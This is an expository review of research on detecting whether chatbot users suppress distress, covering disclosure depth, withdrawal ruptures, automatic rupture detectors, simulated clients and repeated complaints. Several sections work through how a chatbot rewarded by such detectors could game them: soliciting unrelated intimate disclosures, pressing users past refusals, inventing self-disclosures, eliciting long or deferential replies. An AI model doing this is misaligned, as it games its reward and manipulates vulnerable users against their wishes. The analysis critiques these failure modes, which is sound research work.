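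The measures' average correlation with human ratings was 0.66. For disclosure it was 0.62, based on 150 turns rated by three people. That is good enough to study averages over thousands of turns, but a score for one person's four messages could easily be wrong. Chen and colleagues chose equal numbers of general, medium and high turns for this check, so agreement could be lower in ordinary conversations, where the differences between turns may be subtler.

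Clients disclosed more right after the therapist showed empathy or explored (coefficient 0.09 for each). These effects are small, although Chen and colleagues call them strong. They are statistically clear because the analysis covered more than 100,000 turns, but they would do little to explain why a particular user stopped confiding. Neither rapport in the previous session nor the number of sessions so far made a detectable difference to disclosure.

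The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the analysis did not account for how much the client was already disclosing. A client describing her divorce gives the therapist something to be empathetic about, and she will probably keep describing it whatever the therapist says. In addition, the same language model rated both speakers, and it saw the preceding turns when it rated the client's turns. A warm remark from the therapist might have led the model to rate the client's answer as more personal than it was.

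Chen and colleagues expected clients to express more negative emotion when rapport was good, because they would feel safer. Instead, clients expressed slightly less sadness, fear, anxiety and depression after sessions with better rapport (−0.02, p = 0.05). They may have felt better, or they may have felt less willing to talk about feeling bad. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data, from 2,000 hours of transcripts, fit either explanation. The two midnight chats present the same problem.

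### Can a chatbot's replies change disclosure?

Experiments give firmer evidence that a chatbot can get people to disclose more. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews several. People disclosed more when a chatbot asked for information one item at a time, when it made small talk, and when a mental health chatbot revealed things about itself. In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that shared facts, thoughts or feelings, or that matched the user's level of disclosure. The study found some evidence that people replied at the same level as the chatbot.

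Disclosure can also depend on whether people expect the chatbot to remember what they say. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger who would forget the conversation with one that presented itself as a companion who would remember it. Each participant talked to one of the chatbots on two days, about facts on one day and emotions on the other. Among participants who discussed emotions first, those talking to the stranger felt more comfortable disclosing. A drop in disclosure after a developer adds a memory feature might therefore be unrelated to the quality of the replies.

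These experiments compare more and less inviting chatbots. None measures what people hold back after a chatbot dismisses them, so they offer only indirect support for the idea that a dismissive reply suppresses disclosure. The young women Rheinberger and colleagues interviewed described learning to keep quiet around dismissive adults, but their accounts relied on memory and concerned people rather than chatbots.

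Dismissive replies do occur. Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, sent messages about depressed moods to eight commercial chatbots and voice assistants. Some gave irrelevant answers or ignored the emotional request. The study didn't test whether users confided less afterwards.

### Losing interest, or getting comfortable

In a 2021 study, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis asked 118 people to get acquainted with Mitsuku, a social chatbot that predates today's language models, in seven conversations over three weeks. Participants' own ratings of how much they disclosed fell significantly, as did their attraction to the chatbot, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They had come to chat rather than to get help with a particular problem, so disclosure can evidently shrink even when a person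 is neither hiding distress nor getting over it.

Other studies found no general decline. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, had 24 students talk for about five minutes a day to a voice agent that remembered earlier conversations. Over ten sessions, the students' comfort with discussing personal matters and a wide range of topics rose by about 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.7 points in all. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, by Arnold, Krishnamachari and Matarić (2025), 26 students did daily exercises for two weeks. The intimacy of their disclosures fell among those who used a chatbot and rose among those who used a robot. The sample was small, but the result suggests that repetition alone doesn't make people less open.

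People also begin to disclose at different times. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* found this among 25 users of Replika, a companion app, whom it followed for 12 weeks. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used social chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more at follow-up. A developer therefore can't assume one normal curve for disclosure and treat anyone below it as suppressing distress.

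Sumida and colleagues also tried to detect sharp drops in comfort. Their program used 351 features of the students' words, voices and faces, including signs of vulnerability and disclosure. These drops were 18 of the 202 changes between sessions, so guessing would score about 0.09 on their measure of accuracy. The program scored 0.07 when it used data up to and including the session with the drop, and 0.20 when it used only earlier sessions. With 18 drops to learn from, neither score is reliable, and the gap between them may be chance. Still, it is discouraging that the program couldn't detect when a student had become less comfortable, even with video of the session.

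### Old background and new tasks

People have less to explain to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. A user doesn't have to say again who her manager is or what he said about her report, so she will probably state fewer facts, though she may say just as much about her feelings. If she writes, "He's asked to see me tomorrow and I'm dreading it," she has left out the background but not the distress. A detector should therefore score facts and feelings separately.

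An experiment could test this explanation by varying the chatbot's memory. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that started fresh each day, received summaries of earlier chats, or received a summary of a survey the person had filled in beforehand. They found that disclosure patterns could differ depending on how the chatbot was personalized. A developer could use the same design to check whether users give fewer facts only when the chatbot has a memory. If so, the users are probably just avoiding repetition.

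An agent's memory can also encourage disclosure. In Sumida and colleagues' study, students who felt that the agent remembered and understood them were more comfortable disclosing in the next session. A memory failure could have a lasting effect. One student said the agent forgot their cat's name and repeated its earlier questions, and "after that I switched to treating it more as speaking practice."

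This case complicates the most innocent explanation for shallow messages, that the user has turned to a practical task. The student stopped trying to build a relationship because of something the agent did, but their later conversations might look like those of someone who only ever wanted to practise English. A cat's name is not a source of distress, so this isn't suppression. However, someone could give up on confiding in a chatbot in the same way and still find it useful for writing reports.

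Usually, though, a practical question does not conceal distress. Kwok and colleagues describe an exchange in which a person told a human supporter they were anxious about failing a test, and the supporter said the anxiety was valid. When the person moved on to the score, the supporter asked what it was, and offered reassurance again only when the person became self-critical. This seems a sensible way to respond when someone's disclosures become shallower.

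### Which comparisons help?

The most useful comparison is between the change in disclosure on the troubling subject and the change on other subjects. Suppose the user's depth of disclosure falls from 4 to 1 when she talks about her manager but stays at 3 when she talks about her sister. The change specific to her manager is (1 − 4) − (3 − 3) = −3. If her depth had fallen from 4 to 1 on both subjects, the result would be zero, which would suggest that she had lost interest in confiding in the chatbot about anything.

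| Explanation | Depth on the trouble | Depth on other subjects | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replies put her off the subject | Falls | Holds up | Whether the fall follows a poor reply, and whether she is still distressed by an outside measure |
| The problem is solved | Falls | Holds up | Whether she can mention it calmly, and whether an outside measure agrees |
| The novelty has worn off | Falls | Falls | Whether other users show the same fall after as many sessions |
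| The chatbot knows the background | Facts shrink, feelings remain | Facts shrink, feelings remain | Whether the facts return when the memory is off |
| She has turned to practical tasks | Falls | Falls while she is working | Whether depth returns in chats without a task |

The first two rows predict the same depth scores. Comparing topics can rule out a general loss of interest, but it can't separate suppression from resolution. To tell those two apart, a developer would need evidence such as a questionnaire the next day, or at least a later message in which the user mentions her manager.

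The comparison can also miss suppression, because a user whom the chatbot has brushed off may stop confiding about any subject, which would look like fading novelty. The comparison needs several messages on each subject, so it won't work for a user who comes only to complain about her manager.

### Keeping the depth score high

If a developer penalizes a chatbot when disclosure shrinks, the chatbot can avoid the penalty by getting the user to reveal something else. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when average disclosure depth falls below 2.5. The user sends two messages about her manager at level 1. The chatbot then asks about her first love and her biggest regret, and she sends six messages at level 4. Her average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 4) ÷ 8 = 3.25, so the detector raises no alarm, even though she has given up on talking about her manager, which is what she came to discuss.

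The policy could also draw her out by confiding in her first, as the chatbots in *Dialoging Resonance* did. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people exchanged increasingly personal answers with a partner. When the researchers labelled a language model as human, people felt closer to it after emotional conversations than to human partners, apparently because it disclosed more about itself. The label matters, and people may respond less warmly when they know they are talking to a chatbot. A chatbot also has no childhood or broken engagement to describe, so a policy using this method would probably have to invent them.

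Scoring the trouble separately would stop the crudest version of this. But the policy might then connect its intimate questions to the trouble, for example by asking whether the manager reminds the user of her father. A therapist might ask the same question for good reason, and a rating of depth alone wouldn't show whether it helped.

Deeper disclosure isn't a sign that someone is doing well, either. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), emotional distress was a theme in 60.8% of the chats with high disclosure, and suicidal thoughts in 18%. Using chatbots for companionship was also more strongly associated with low well-being among people who disclosed more to them. Unhappy people may have more to confide, but a developer who treats deeper disclosure as a success could be mistaking growing misery for progress.

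### Pressing people to reveal more

A reward for depth can also train a chatbot to ignore a refusal. Suppose the reward is the level of the user's next message, or zero if she leaves, and she writes, "I'd rather not talk about my dad." If the chatbot drops the subject, she sends a level 1 message about her report, for a reward of 1. If it presses her, six times out of ten she gives in and sends a level 4 message, and otherwise she leaves. The average reward for pressing her is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so training would favour it.

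Even without such a reward, some people find chatbots hard to stop talking to. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters, and one recalled, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening." Several complained that the chatbot ended every reply with a question. One said the questions "really made me spiral worse" and that talking to a human therapist afterwards resolved what the chatbot had amplified. These interviews can't show how common this is or whether training caused it, but they show that more disclosure can leave someone feeling worse.

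Akbulut and colleagues found a related problem in a pilot with 119 people, where the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. Before the main study, they changed the model's instructions in every version of the chatbot to reduce this. Rewarding a model for deeper disclosure would encourage the escalation.

Disclosure also carries a privacy risk. Vecchione and colleagues note that chats lack the legal confidentiality of clinical care and that courts can subpoena them. One participant said that anyone who logged in to their chatbot accounts could find their deepest fears and insecurities. Someone who reveals less after considering these risks has made a reasonable decision, and a detector that flags it as a problem would make the chatbot more likely to press them to reveal more.

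A chatbot might also treat every shallow message as a cover for something deeper. Kwok and colleagues tested models with simulated users whose earlier messages differed in depth. One user talked about concentrating on work and climbing. When the user's earlier messages had started out less personal and gradually deepened, Qwen3-32B called this a smart way to manage energy. When the earlier messages had been consistently vulnerable, it called the same sort of explanation a "shield" against what the user was "really" feeling. In another chat, a simulated student mentioned panic attacks, then spent several messages on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the student needed to find the project's marking guide, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up the panic attacks again.

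Kwok and colleagues don't know whether real users would find such replies attentive or unnecessary. Someone who was hiding distress might welcome the reminder as a chance to talk about it. Someone who had recovered, or who only wanted the marking guide, would have a reason to tell the chatbot less next time.

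## Do short, compliant replies signal suppression?

A reply such as "I guess" most suggests suppression when the user has just objected to the chatbot's advice, as in the second midnight chat. It would be unremarkable if the chatbot had asked whether opening the window might help her sleep. A detector therefore has to evaluate a short reply together with the message before it, and even that doesn't show whether the user is still distressed.

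Therapy researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. They call a strain between client and therapist a rupture. In a confrontation rupture, the client complains or pushes back. In a withdrawal rupture, the client pulls away or appeases the therapist. Withdrawal is the closest thing in this research to suppression, because the client holds something back in response to how the conversation is going, though it may be irritation with the therapist rather than distress.

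### Seven ways of pulling back

The Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) is a manual by Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran that trained observers use to code ruptures in therapy sessions. It lists seven markers of confrontation and seven of withdrawal. The withdrawal markers are below, with invented examples that all come from the user with the harsh manager.

| Withdrawal marker | What the client does | Example |
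|---|---|---|
| Minimal response | Goes silent or barely answers when the therapist tries to start or continue a discussion | "Fine." |
| Denial | Denies an obvious feeling, or the importance of something that plainly matters | "I'm not upset. I just haven't slept since Tuesday." |
| Deference and appeasement | Complies too readily, which avoids conflict | "You're right, it's only feedback. Sorry for going on about it." |
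| Content/affect split | Shows a feeling that doesn't match the story | "He tore me apart in front of everyone, haha, it was hilarious." |
| Abstract communication | Uses vague language that keeps the therapist away from the feeling | "Every workplace has its own feedback culture." |
| Avoidant storytelling or topic shift | Tells stories or changes the subject to avoid the work | "Nobody in that meeting room can ever get the projector going." |
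| Self-criticism and hopelessness | Sinks into self-blame that shuts the therapist out | "There's no point. I'd mess up whatever you suggested." |

A program that counts words would catch the first of these and probably miss most of the others.

The manual also defines the markers by what they do in the conversation. A short answer is a minimal response only if it shuts down the therapist's attempt to engage the client. For example, answering "yes" when asked whether the manager sits on the same floor doesn't qualify. Deference matters because it makes it harder for the therapist to know what the client thinks. An observer has to judge this from the whole exchange.

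Trained observers can code ruptures consistently. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* (Künsch, Fürer and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement between 3RS raters of 0.85 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. There is also some evidence that the codes relate to patients' reasons for leaving therapy, as given in interviews afterwards. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a study of 35 adolescents, of whom 14 finished treatment, 14 dropped out dissatisfied and 7 left because they had got what they needed. The dissatisfied group had more ruptures, which often went unresolved, while those who had got what they needed were similar to those who finished. The groups are small, and the comparison covers ruptures of every kind, so it doesn't show that short replies alone predict dissatisfaction.

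### Agreeing to avoid an argument

Clients can sometimes explain what they were holding back if asked soon afterwards. In *Clients' Accounts of Resistance in Counselling*, Rennie (1994) played people a tape of their own counselling session and asked what they had been thinking at each moment. Some said they had resisted because they had mixed feelings about the counsellor's approach. In related work on deference, Rennie found that clients often kept such doubts to themselves, partly because they were afraid of criticizing the therapist.

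Researchers could use the same method with chatbots by reviewing a chat with the user the next morning and stopping at "I guess" to ask her to explain it. Her explanation might be partly a reconstruction, but it would still be better evidence than the two words alone.

People also use short replies to resist advice without openly refusing it. In 1992, the conversation analysts John Heritage and Sue Sefi described this in recordings of British health visitors, nurses who call on families at home, advising first-time mothers. A mother might answer advice with just "mm hm" or "yeah", without saying that it was news to her or that she would follow it. Heritage and Sefi treated these replies as passive resistance. But a mother may resist advice on bathing her baby because she already knows how to do it, in which case she may be bored but isn't hiding distress.

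When reading chats, it is useful to distinguish replies that commit the user to an action, such as "Thanks, I'll email him at nine", from those that don't. A user who answers a suggested breathing exercise with "OK, thanks" hasn't committed to doing it, though she may still do it.

A friendly tone doesn't rule out withdrawal either. Luo, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology*, coded training films in which one patient, Gloria, has a session with each of three therapists. At moments when there was more withdrawal, Gloria was warmer with Carl Rogers and more dominant with Albert Ellis, although the researchers had expected withdrawal to look cold and submissive. Three demonstration sessions with one patient can't establish a general rule, but they show why a program that scores warmth could mistake appeasement for a good conversation.

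### The first automatic detectors

In *Automatic Identification of Ruptures in Transcribed Psychotherapy Sessions*, Tsakalidis, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues (2021) made what they describe as the first attempt to detect ruptures from transcripts. They used transcripts of 873 Hebrew-language sessions with 68 clients at a university clinic. After each session, client and therapist separately rated how much tension, misunderstanding or conflict they had felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (constantly). Any rating above 1 counted as a rupture.

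These ratings alone show how hard the task is. Clients reported a rupture in 180 of the 801 sessions that both people rated. In 72 of those 180 sessions (40%), the therapist reported none, despite being able to hear the client's voice and see the client's face. Therapists also reported ruptures in 280 sessions where the client reported none. Some of those may have been false alarms, and in others the client may have been as deferential on the questionnaire as in the session.

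Tsakalidis and colleagues measured their program with an F-score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of ruptures that the program catches):

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 sessions in 100 contain a rupture, and a program flags 20 sessions, 10 of them correctly. Precision and recall for ruptures are both 0.5, so F is 0.5. The program marks the other 80 sessions as having no rupture, 70 of them correctly, which gives an F of 0.875 for sessions without a rupture. The macro F-score is the average of the two, about 0.69, or 69 on a 100-point scale. A program that always answered "no rupture" would be right 80% of the time, but its macro F-score would be only 44 because its F for ruptures would be zero.

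The baseline to beat is a program that always answers "no rupture". For ruptures that clients reported, the best model scored 61.9 and the baseline 59.0. The baseline is higher than in the example probably because the team averaged the scores client by client, and "no rupture" is always right for a client who never reported one. For ruptures that therapists reported, the best model beat the baseline by more, 46.7 to 37.5.

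In 72 sessions, only the client reported a rupture. A model trained on therapists' ratings flagged 29 of these sessions (40%), which sounds like the most promising result for detecting suppression. Most of the 29 seemed to involve withdrawal ruptures. In one, a woman says she has nobody to support her and feels tired of it all. The therapist reminds her that last time she had felt closer to her husband. She answers, "Yes, I should try to get closer to him, I don't know ..." To the next question she says only, "I don't know."

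But catching 40% of hidden ruptures is useful only if the model flags a smaller share of other sessions. In the 341 sessions where neither person reported a rupture, the therapist-trained model or its client-trained counterpart raised a false alarm in 136 (also 40%). The published figures don't separate the two models' errors, so the therapist-trained model's own false alarm rate may have been well below 40%, or it may have flagged hidden ruptures no more often than calm sessions.

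The method is also out of date, because a current language model can detect whether "I don't know" came before or after the therapist's remark about the husband. The program couldn't, because it turned each word into a list of numbers and averaged them over a whole session. The 2021 scores show how little information the average of a client's words contained, and they don't establish a limit on what software can do.

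Reported figures are higher for later tools, though some are hard to interpret. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a detector called RECAP to find moments of resistance in real text counselling in China. Its reported accuracy is 91.41%, but a program that never detected resistance would reach 90% if only one message in ten were resistant. Resistance also includes open disagreement, which is much easier to spot than a compliant reply such as "I guess". In the example Li and colleagues print, the client insists that her mother is the one who ought to change.

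### Scripted ruptures

Current language models are very good at identifying withdrawal markers in scripted conversations. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 chats between a user and a chatbot, each about five turns long and containing one or two 3RS markers. Three models labelled all 21 chats, and 22 mental health professionals and trainees labelled seven each.

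| Who labelled the chats | Right broad category (of 6) | Right exact marker (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Extended Thinking | 100% | 95.2% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 100% | 90.5% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 55.8% |

Lee and colleagues adapted the chats from the 3RS manual and gave the models the manual's definitions, so the task was to match textbook examples to textbook descriptions. The results therefore don't show that the models understand withdrawal better than clinicians do. Knowing the labels evidently helped the experts. Those who already knew the 3RS fairly well chose the right category 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the others, while years of clinical experience made no detectable difference.

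Experts tended to disagree with the script about whether a user was pushing back or pulling away, which is often hard to tell from a few typed lines. In one chat, the user was meant to be defending herself against criticism, a confrontation marker, but all seven experts who read it chose minimal response. In another, six of seven mistook avoidant storytelling for an open rejection of the chatbot's suggestion. When the user with the harsh manager wrote "It was two figures," she could have been defending her report or trying to end the discussion.

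All 21 chats contained a rupture, so the study can't show how often a model would mistake a contented user's "ok thanks" for withdrawal. A developer would need to know that error rate before using a model to detect withdrawal.

A second study did measure false alarms, with simulated clients. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built ALLY, a system in which one program plays a client and another plays a counsellor. The client has a hidden state: the relationship is intact, slightly strained (a micro rupture), badly strained (a major rupture) or under repair. Each client also has a few sore points, such as a counsellor who presses for details. After each counsellor message, a language model judges whether it touched a sore point. Touching one lightly starts a micro rupture. Touching one directly, or touching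 any sore point during a micro rupture, causes a major rupture. The client's next reply depends on the new state, which the counsellor has to infer from the words.

One client, Marcus, is afraid that a cinema will ask him to leave because he goes alone. The counsellor keeps asking for his exact thoughts. "Nothing comes to mind," he replies. "I guess I'm not explaining it very well." When the counsellor asks about bodily sensations, he says, "I don't know. It's probably nothing." The counsellor remarks that his answers have been getting shorter and asks how that part of the conversation was for him. He says he felt pushed to come up with details.

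Across 228 sessions, the counsellor noticed 57 of 59 major ruptures (96.6%) and 95 of 117 micro ruptures (81.2%) within two turns. It raised 29 false alarms in the 5,635 turns when nothing was wrong (0.5%). That rate is low, but a million ten-turn chats would still produce about 50,000 false alarms.

These figures would probably be worse with real people. The simulator assigns each client a style of showing strain taken directly from the 3RS markers, so a strained client nearly always displays a textbook sign. Chai and colleagues warn that real ruptures may be subtler or masked, and they advise against extrapolating the detection rates to real counselling. The same language model, GPT-6 Luna, generated both the clients' and the counsellor's replies, which may have made the clients' hints easier for the counsellor to recognize. Twenty licensed therapists gave the ruptures a respectable average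 of 3.72 out of 5 for realism, but realistic ruptures can still be unusually clear.

Other simulators script compliance more directly. *PatientAct* (2026) lists "Minimal Talk" and "Compliance Without Engagement" among its clients' resistance patterns. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) includes a "compliant" type of resistance, which typically appears when the counsellor invites the client to go beyond surface agreement. These simulated clients are useful for training counsellors, who otherwise practise on simulations that cooperate too easily. But a detector trained on them would learn how a language model writes when told to comply without engaging, and real users who do this may write differently.

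### What typing leaves out

In speech, a minimal response often comes with silence. Künsch and colleagues measured this in 242 therapy sessions with 22 adolescents who had borderline personality disorder or some of its features. Trained observers marked 516 ruptures using the 3RS, and minimal response was the most common marker in these patients. A program then measured the pauses in each ten-second segment of audio, without using a transcript.

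Pauses took up 30.6% of the time outside ruptures and 41.5% during them. In withdrawal ruptures with minimal responses, the figure was almost 49%. Silence began to increase about 25 seconds before the point observers marked as the start of a withdrawal rupture. Given one stretch with minimal responses and one without, a classifier using only pauses would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. The most informative pauses were those where the therapist spoke both before and after, presumably because the patient had not taken a turn to speak.

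The classifier's success is partly a matter of definition, since silence counts as a minimal response. Künsch and colleagues also tested it on other ruptures from the same 22 patients, so it might do worse with new patients. In 27 cases, observers marked minimal responses within ruptures that were mainly confrontations, because people can go quiet out of anger as well as resignation.

Still, the study identifies evidence that a typed chat mostly lacks. A chatbot normally waits for the user to write, so she can't skip a turn while it keeps talking. A chat log may record that she took three minutes to type "I guess", but not whether she spent them writing and deleting a paragraph about her manager or making tea. The experts in Lee and colleagues' study also missed this kind of evidence. One said that a user who called a family fight "funny" might have been sarcastic, and that there was no way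 to know without context.

### Short replies from people who are fine

Some people usually write short messages. When Lee and colleagues showed experts a chat scripted as an example of minimal response, one said it could be disengagement, but wouldn't be a rupture if the client usually gave short answers. A detector can allow for this by comparing each reply with the user's own average. A five-word reply is normal for someone who averages six words a message but short for someone who averages forty. This doesn't help with new users, who have no average yet and may already be distressed in their first conversation.

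Tiredness is another ordinary reason for short replies. Both midnight chats end with the user going to bed, and people tend to write less when they are about to sleep. Fatigue is a good explanation if her replies shrink gradually whatever the subject, but a worse one if they drop from thirty words to two right after the chatbot tells her that everybody gets criticized.

Politeness also varies between places and settings. Someone who thinks it rude to contradict a person trying to help may bring the same manners to a chatbot. Someone writing in a second language may use "OK, thank you" because it is safe. The research gives little guidance on how to adjust for this. All the experts in Lee and colleagues' study worked within one country's medical system, and Tsakalidis and colleagues list the shared background of their clients and therapists as a limitation. A detector tuned on American chats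 could flag courteous users elsewhere as suppressing distress and treat blunt ones as healthy.

Satisfied users also send short replies. In the first midnight chat, the user contributes most of the content, and by the end she has nothing left to say but thanks. In the second chat, the short reply follows an objection that the chatbot never answered. A detector that checks whether the chatbot answered the user's last objection would separate these two chats better than one that measures reply length. It would fail for the most deferential users, who never object.

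### How a policy could get longer replies

If a developer penalizes short replies, a chatbot can avoid the penalty by asking questions that need long answers. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when a user's last three messages average fewer than eight words. The user has written "I guess" and "OK", and the chatbot asks what she did this evening. She answers, "Pasta, around eight. Then I watched two episodes of something, answered a few emails, brushed my teeth and lay there looking at the ceiling." Her average is now (2 + 1 + 24) ÷ 3 = 9 words, so the detector raises no alarm, although she has written nothing more about the meeting.

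A policy could also get her to agree at greater length by asking, "Can you put in your own words why it helps to see this as feedback?" She might answer, "It's useful to see it as feedback because I can't control what he says, only what I do about it." That twenty-word answer sounds thoughtful, but an observer who remembered that she had rejected the idea a minute earlier might still code it as deference. To catch this, a detector would have to compare what she said before and after the advice and decide whether she had changed her mind or given in.

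The obvious corrections create new loopholes. If the detector ignores short answers to yes-or-no questions, the policy can ask more of those questions ("Are you feeling a little calmer?"). If it compares each reply with the user's average length, the policy can keep replies short from the start so that there is no drop to detect. If it counts disagreement as a healthy sign, the policy can provoke disagreement about something trivial, for example by using the wrong pronoun for the user's manager.

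The chatbot, rather than the user, could be the one agreeing. A user it supports on every point has no reason to give short answers and may write at length about how unfair everyone is. The experts in Lee and colleagues' study were divided on the value of such agreement. Some thought it was valuable just after a strain, when a person needs to feel heard. Others said it settles nothing if it simply continues, and one associated too much of it with avoidance. Checking for short, compliant replies would miss this problem, because the user writes a lot and the chatbot is the one complying.

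Some measures would reward the wrong outcome. *ODRA* (2026), a system for generating practice therapy sessions, includes a prompt for estimating a patient's resistance from 0 to 1 using only the patient's latest statement and the previous estimate. In one of the prompt's examples, the previous estimate is 0.7 and the patient then moves into "passive agreement and ambivalence", which counts as a fall in resistance. This is reasonable as a description of resistance, since the patient has stopped fighting. The prompt also calls for a rating of how clear the signal is, so that a vague reply can carry less weight.

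But suppose a developer rewarded a chatbot for lowering users' resistance scores on such a scale. The user in the second midnight chat would score high when she objects that sleep isn't the problem and lower when she writes "I guess", so the chatbot would be rewarded for the reply that made her give up.

Like ALLY's counsellor with Marcus, a chatbot could point out that the user's answers have become shorter and ask whether it has missed something. This would make it easier for some users to object. But satisfied users would find the question tiresome after every "thanks", and a user who has been agreeing to avoid an argument can easily answer, "No, it's fine."

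## What does it mean when the same complaint returns in later sessions?

A complaint that returns in a later session is fair evidence that the problem continued after an earlier session ended calmly. It is weaker evidence that the user was suppressing distress, because problems also return after good conversations. The absence of a repeated complaint shows very little, since a user who got no help from the chatbot with her manager has good reason not to mention him again.

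Developers might like this signature because it checks an earlier impression against later behaviour. Both midnight chats end with the same words. If one of the users writes a week later, "I still can't stop thinking about that meeting," the developer learns something that her goodnight message didn't show, without sending her a questionnaire. But this only works if she comes back and raises the subject, which means she is expressing her distress again. The signature also misses users who have abandoned the chatbot, because they have no later sessions to check.

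### Raising it again with the doctor

The best-known evidence comes from *A study of patient clues and physician responses in primary care* (Levinson, Gorawara-Bhat and Lamb, 2000), which analysed recordings of 116 routine visits to 54 primary care doctors and 62 surgeons. About half of the visits contained at least one clue, meaning a direct or indirect comment about the patient's feelings or personal life. Surgeons responded positively to patients' emotions in 38% of cases, and primary care doctors in 21%. More often, they missed the opportunity, for example by changing the subject.

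*Clinician Response to Patient Emotion* (Beach, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which patients brought up the same concern more than once in 53% of the visits where doctors had missed an opportunity to respond. That is more modest than the University of Chicago Medical Center's press release about the study, *Physicians often miss patient communication clues* (2000), which said these patients would raise the issue again, "usually more than once". Some of the patients who didn't repeat a concern may have been just as worried. The 53% also needs to be compared with the rate for concerns that doctors acknowledged, because patients may repeat those too.

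Beach and colleagues note that nobody had replicated the study, and they examined the question with more data. They recorded 342 patients with 41 clinicians at two American HIV clinics. A coder marked 1,028 emotional expressions and noted whether each was new or repeated an earlier one. If a patient said three times that they had lost their job, the second and third mentions were repetitions, while a worry about a scan was a separate concern. About half of the expressions were repetitions.

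The table shows how the odds of repetition varied with the clinician's response. A figure below 1 means patients were less likely to repeat themselves after that response than after others. The categories overlap because advice can refer to a worry explicitly.

| Clinician's response | Odds ratio for repetition |
|---|---|
| Neutral or passive, such as "mm hm" | 1.95 |
| Refers explicitly to the worry or the feeling | 0.61 |
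| Gives information or advice | 0.50 |
| Blocks further discussion | 0.36 |

If patients repeated themselves after half of all other responses, an odds ratio of 0.61 would mean that they did so after about 38% of explicit responses, and 0.36 would mean about 26% after blocking.

Beach and colleagues think that patients repeated a worry less often after explicit responses because they felt heard. Patients whose clinicians blocked the subject had the lowest odds of repeating a worry, and that explanation doesn't fit them. If a hospital had judged its clinicians by how rarely patients repeated a worry, blocking would have looked like the best technique.

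Some of this pattern may be due to timing. Clinicians gave more advice and did more blocking as visits went on, when patients had less time left to repeat anything. Beach and colleagues allowed for timing when they analysed the length of visits, but they don't report doing so for repetition. Both medical studies also cover repetition only within a single visit, so a patient who dropped a subject could still have raised it at a later one.

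### People who contact a helpline again

Helplines provide evidence over longer periods. In *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024) studied 26,910 users of Open Up, a free text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong, and found that 34.5% used the service again within a year of their first session.

Returning users reported feeling slightly better after their first session than one-time users did, averaging 4.01 out of 5 against 3.91. We would expect the opposite if people mostly came back because the first session had failed. Only about 16% answered the survey, so the difference may not hold for everyone. Returning users were also more likely to have left the first session without an agreed ending (52% against 43%). Xu and colleagues suggest that satisfaction may have encouraged people to return, while some one-time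 users may have stayed away because the service hadn't helped.

But a user may return without raising the same complaint. Xu and colleagues describe returning users as people who reiterate the same issues, but they base their comparison with one-time users on first sessions, so it doesn't show how many people came back with the same problem.

Counting complaints instead of people would also distort the picture. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) reports that 3% of callers to Lifeline in Australia made 60% of the calls. That works out at about 95 calls each over 18 months, compared with fewer than two for everyone else. A developer who counted every repeated complaint on a similar service would mostly be measuring a small group of very troubled people.

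Those callers often repeated themselves for reasons that had little to do with how the last call went. In a survey of 69 frequent callers, 86% said they regularly called to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, and 59% said there was nobody else they could talk to. Only 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. Pirkis and colleagues still regard frequent calling as a sign that the service isn't meeting people's needs, and they think unlimited anonymous calls reinforce the habit. They may well be right, but a service can fail to resolve someone's distress without suppressing it, and these callers kept telling Lifeline how they felt.

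### Asking an assistant again

People also repeat requests that a general-purpose assistant has failed to meet. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this in two public collections of chats. They counted rephrasing as one of four kinds of negative feedback, along with pointing out an error, correcting it and asking for clarification. Feedback of some kind appeared in more than half of users' later messages.

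Feedback was hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Newer models would probably do better. But human annotators also disagreed fairly often about the kind of feedback (agreement of 0.60, where 0 is chance), and they were judging messages within one chat rather than messages sent a week apart.

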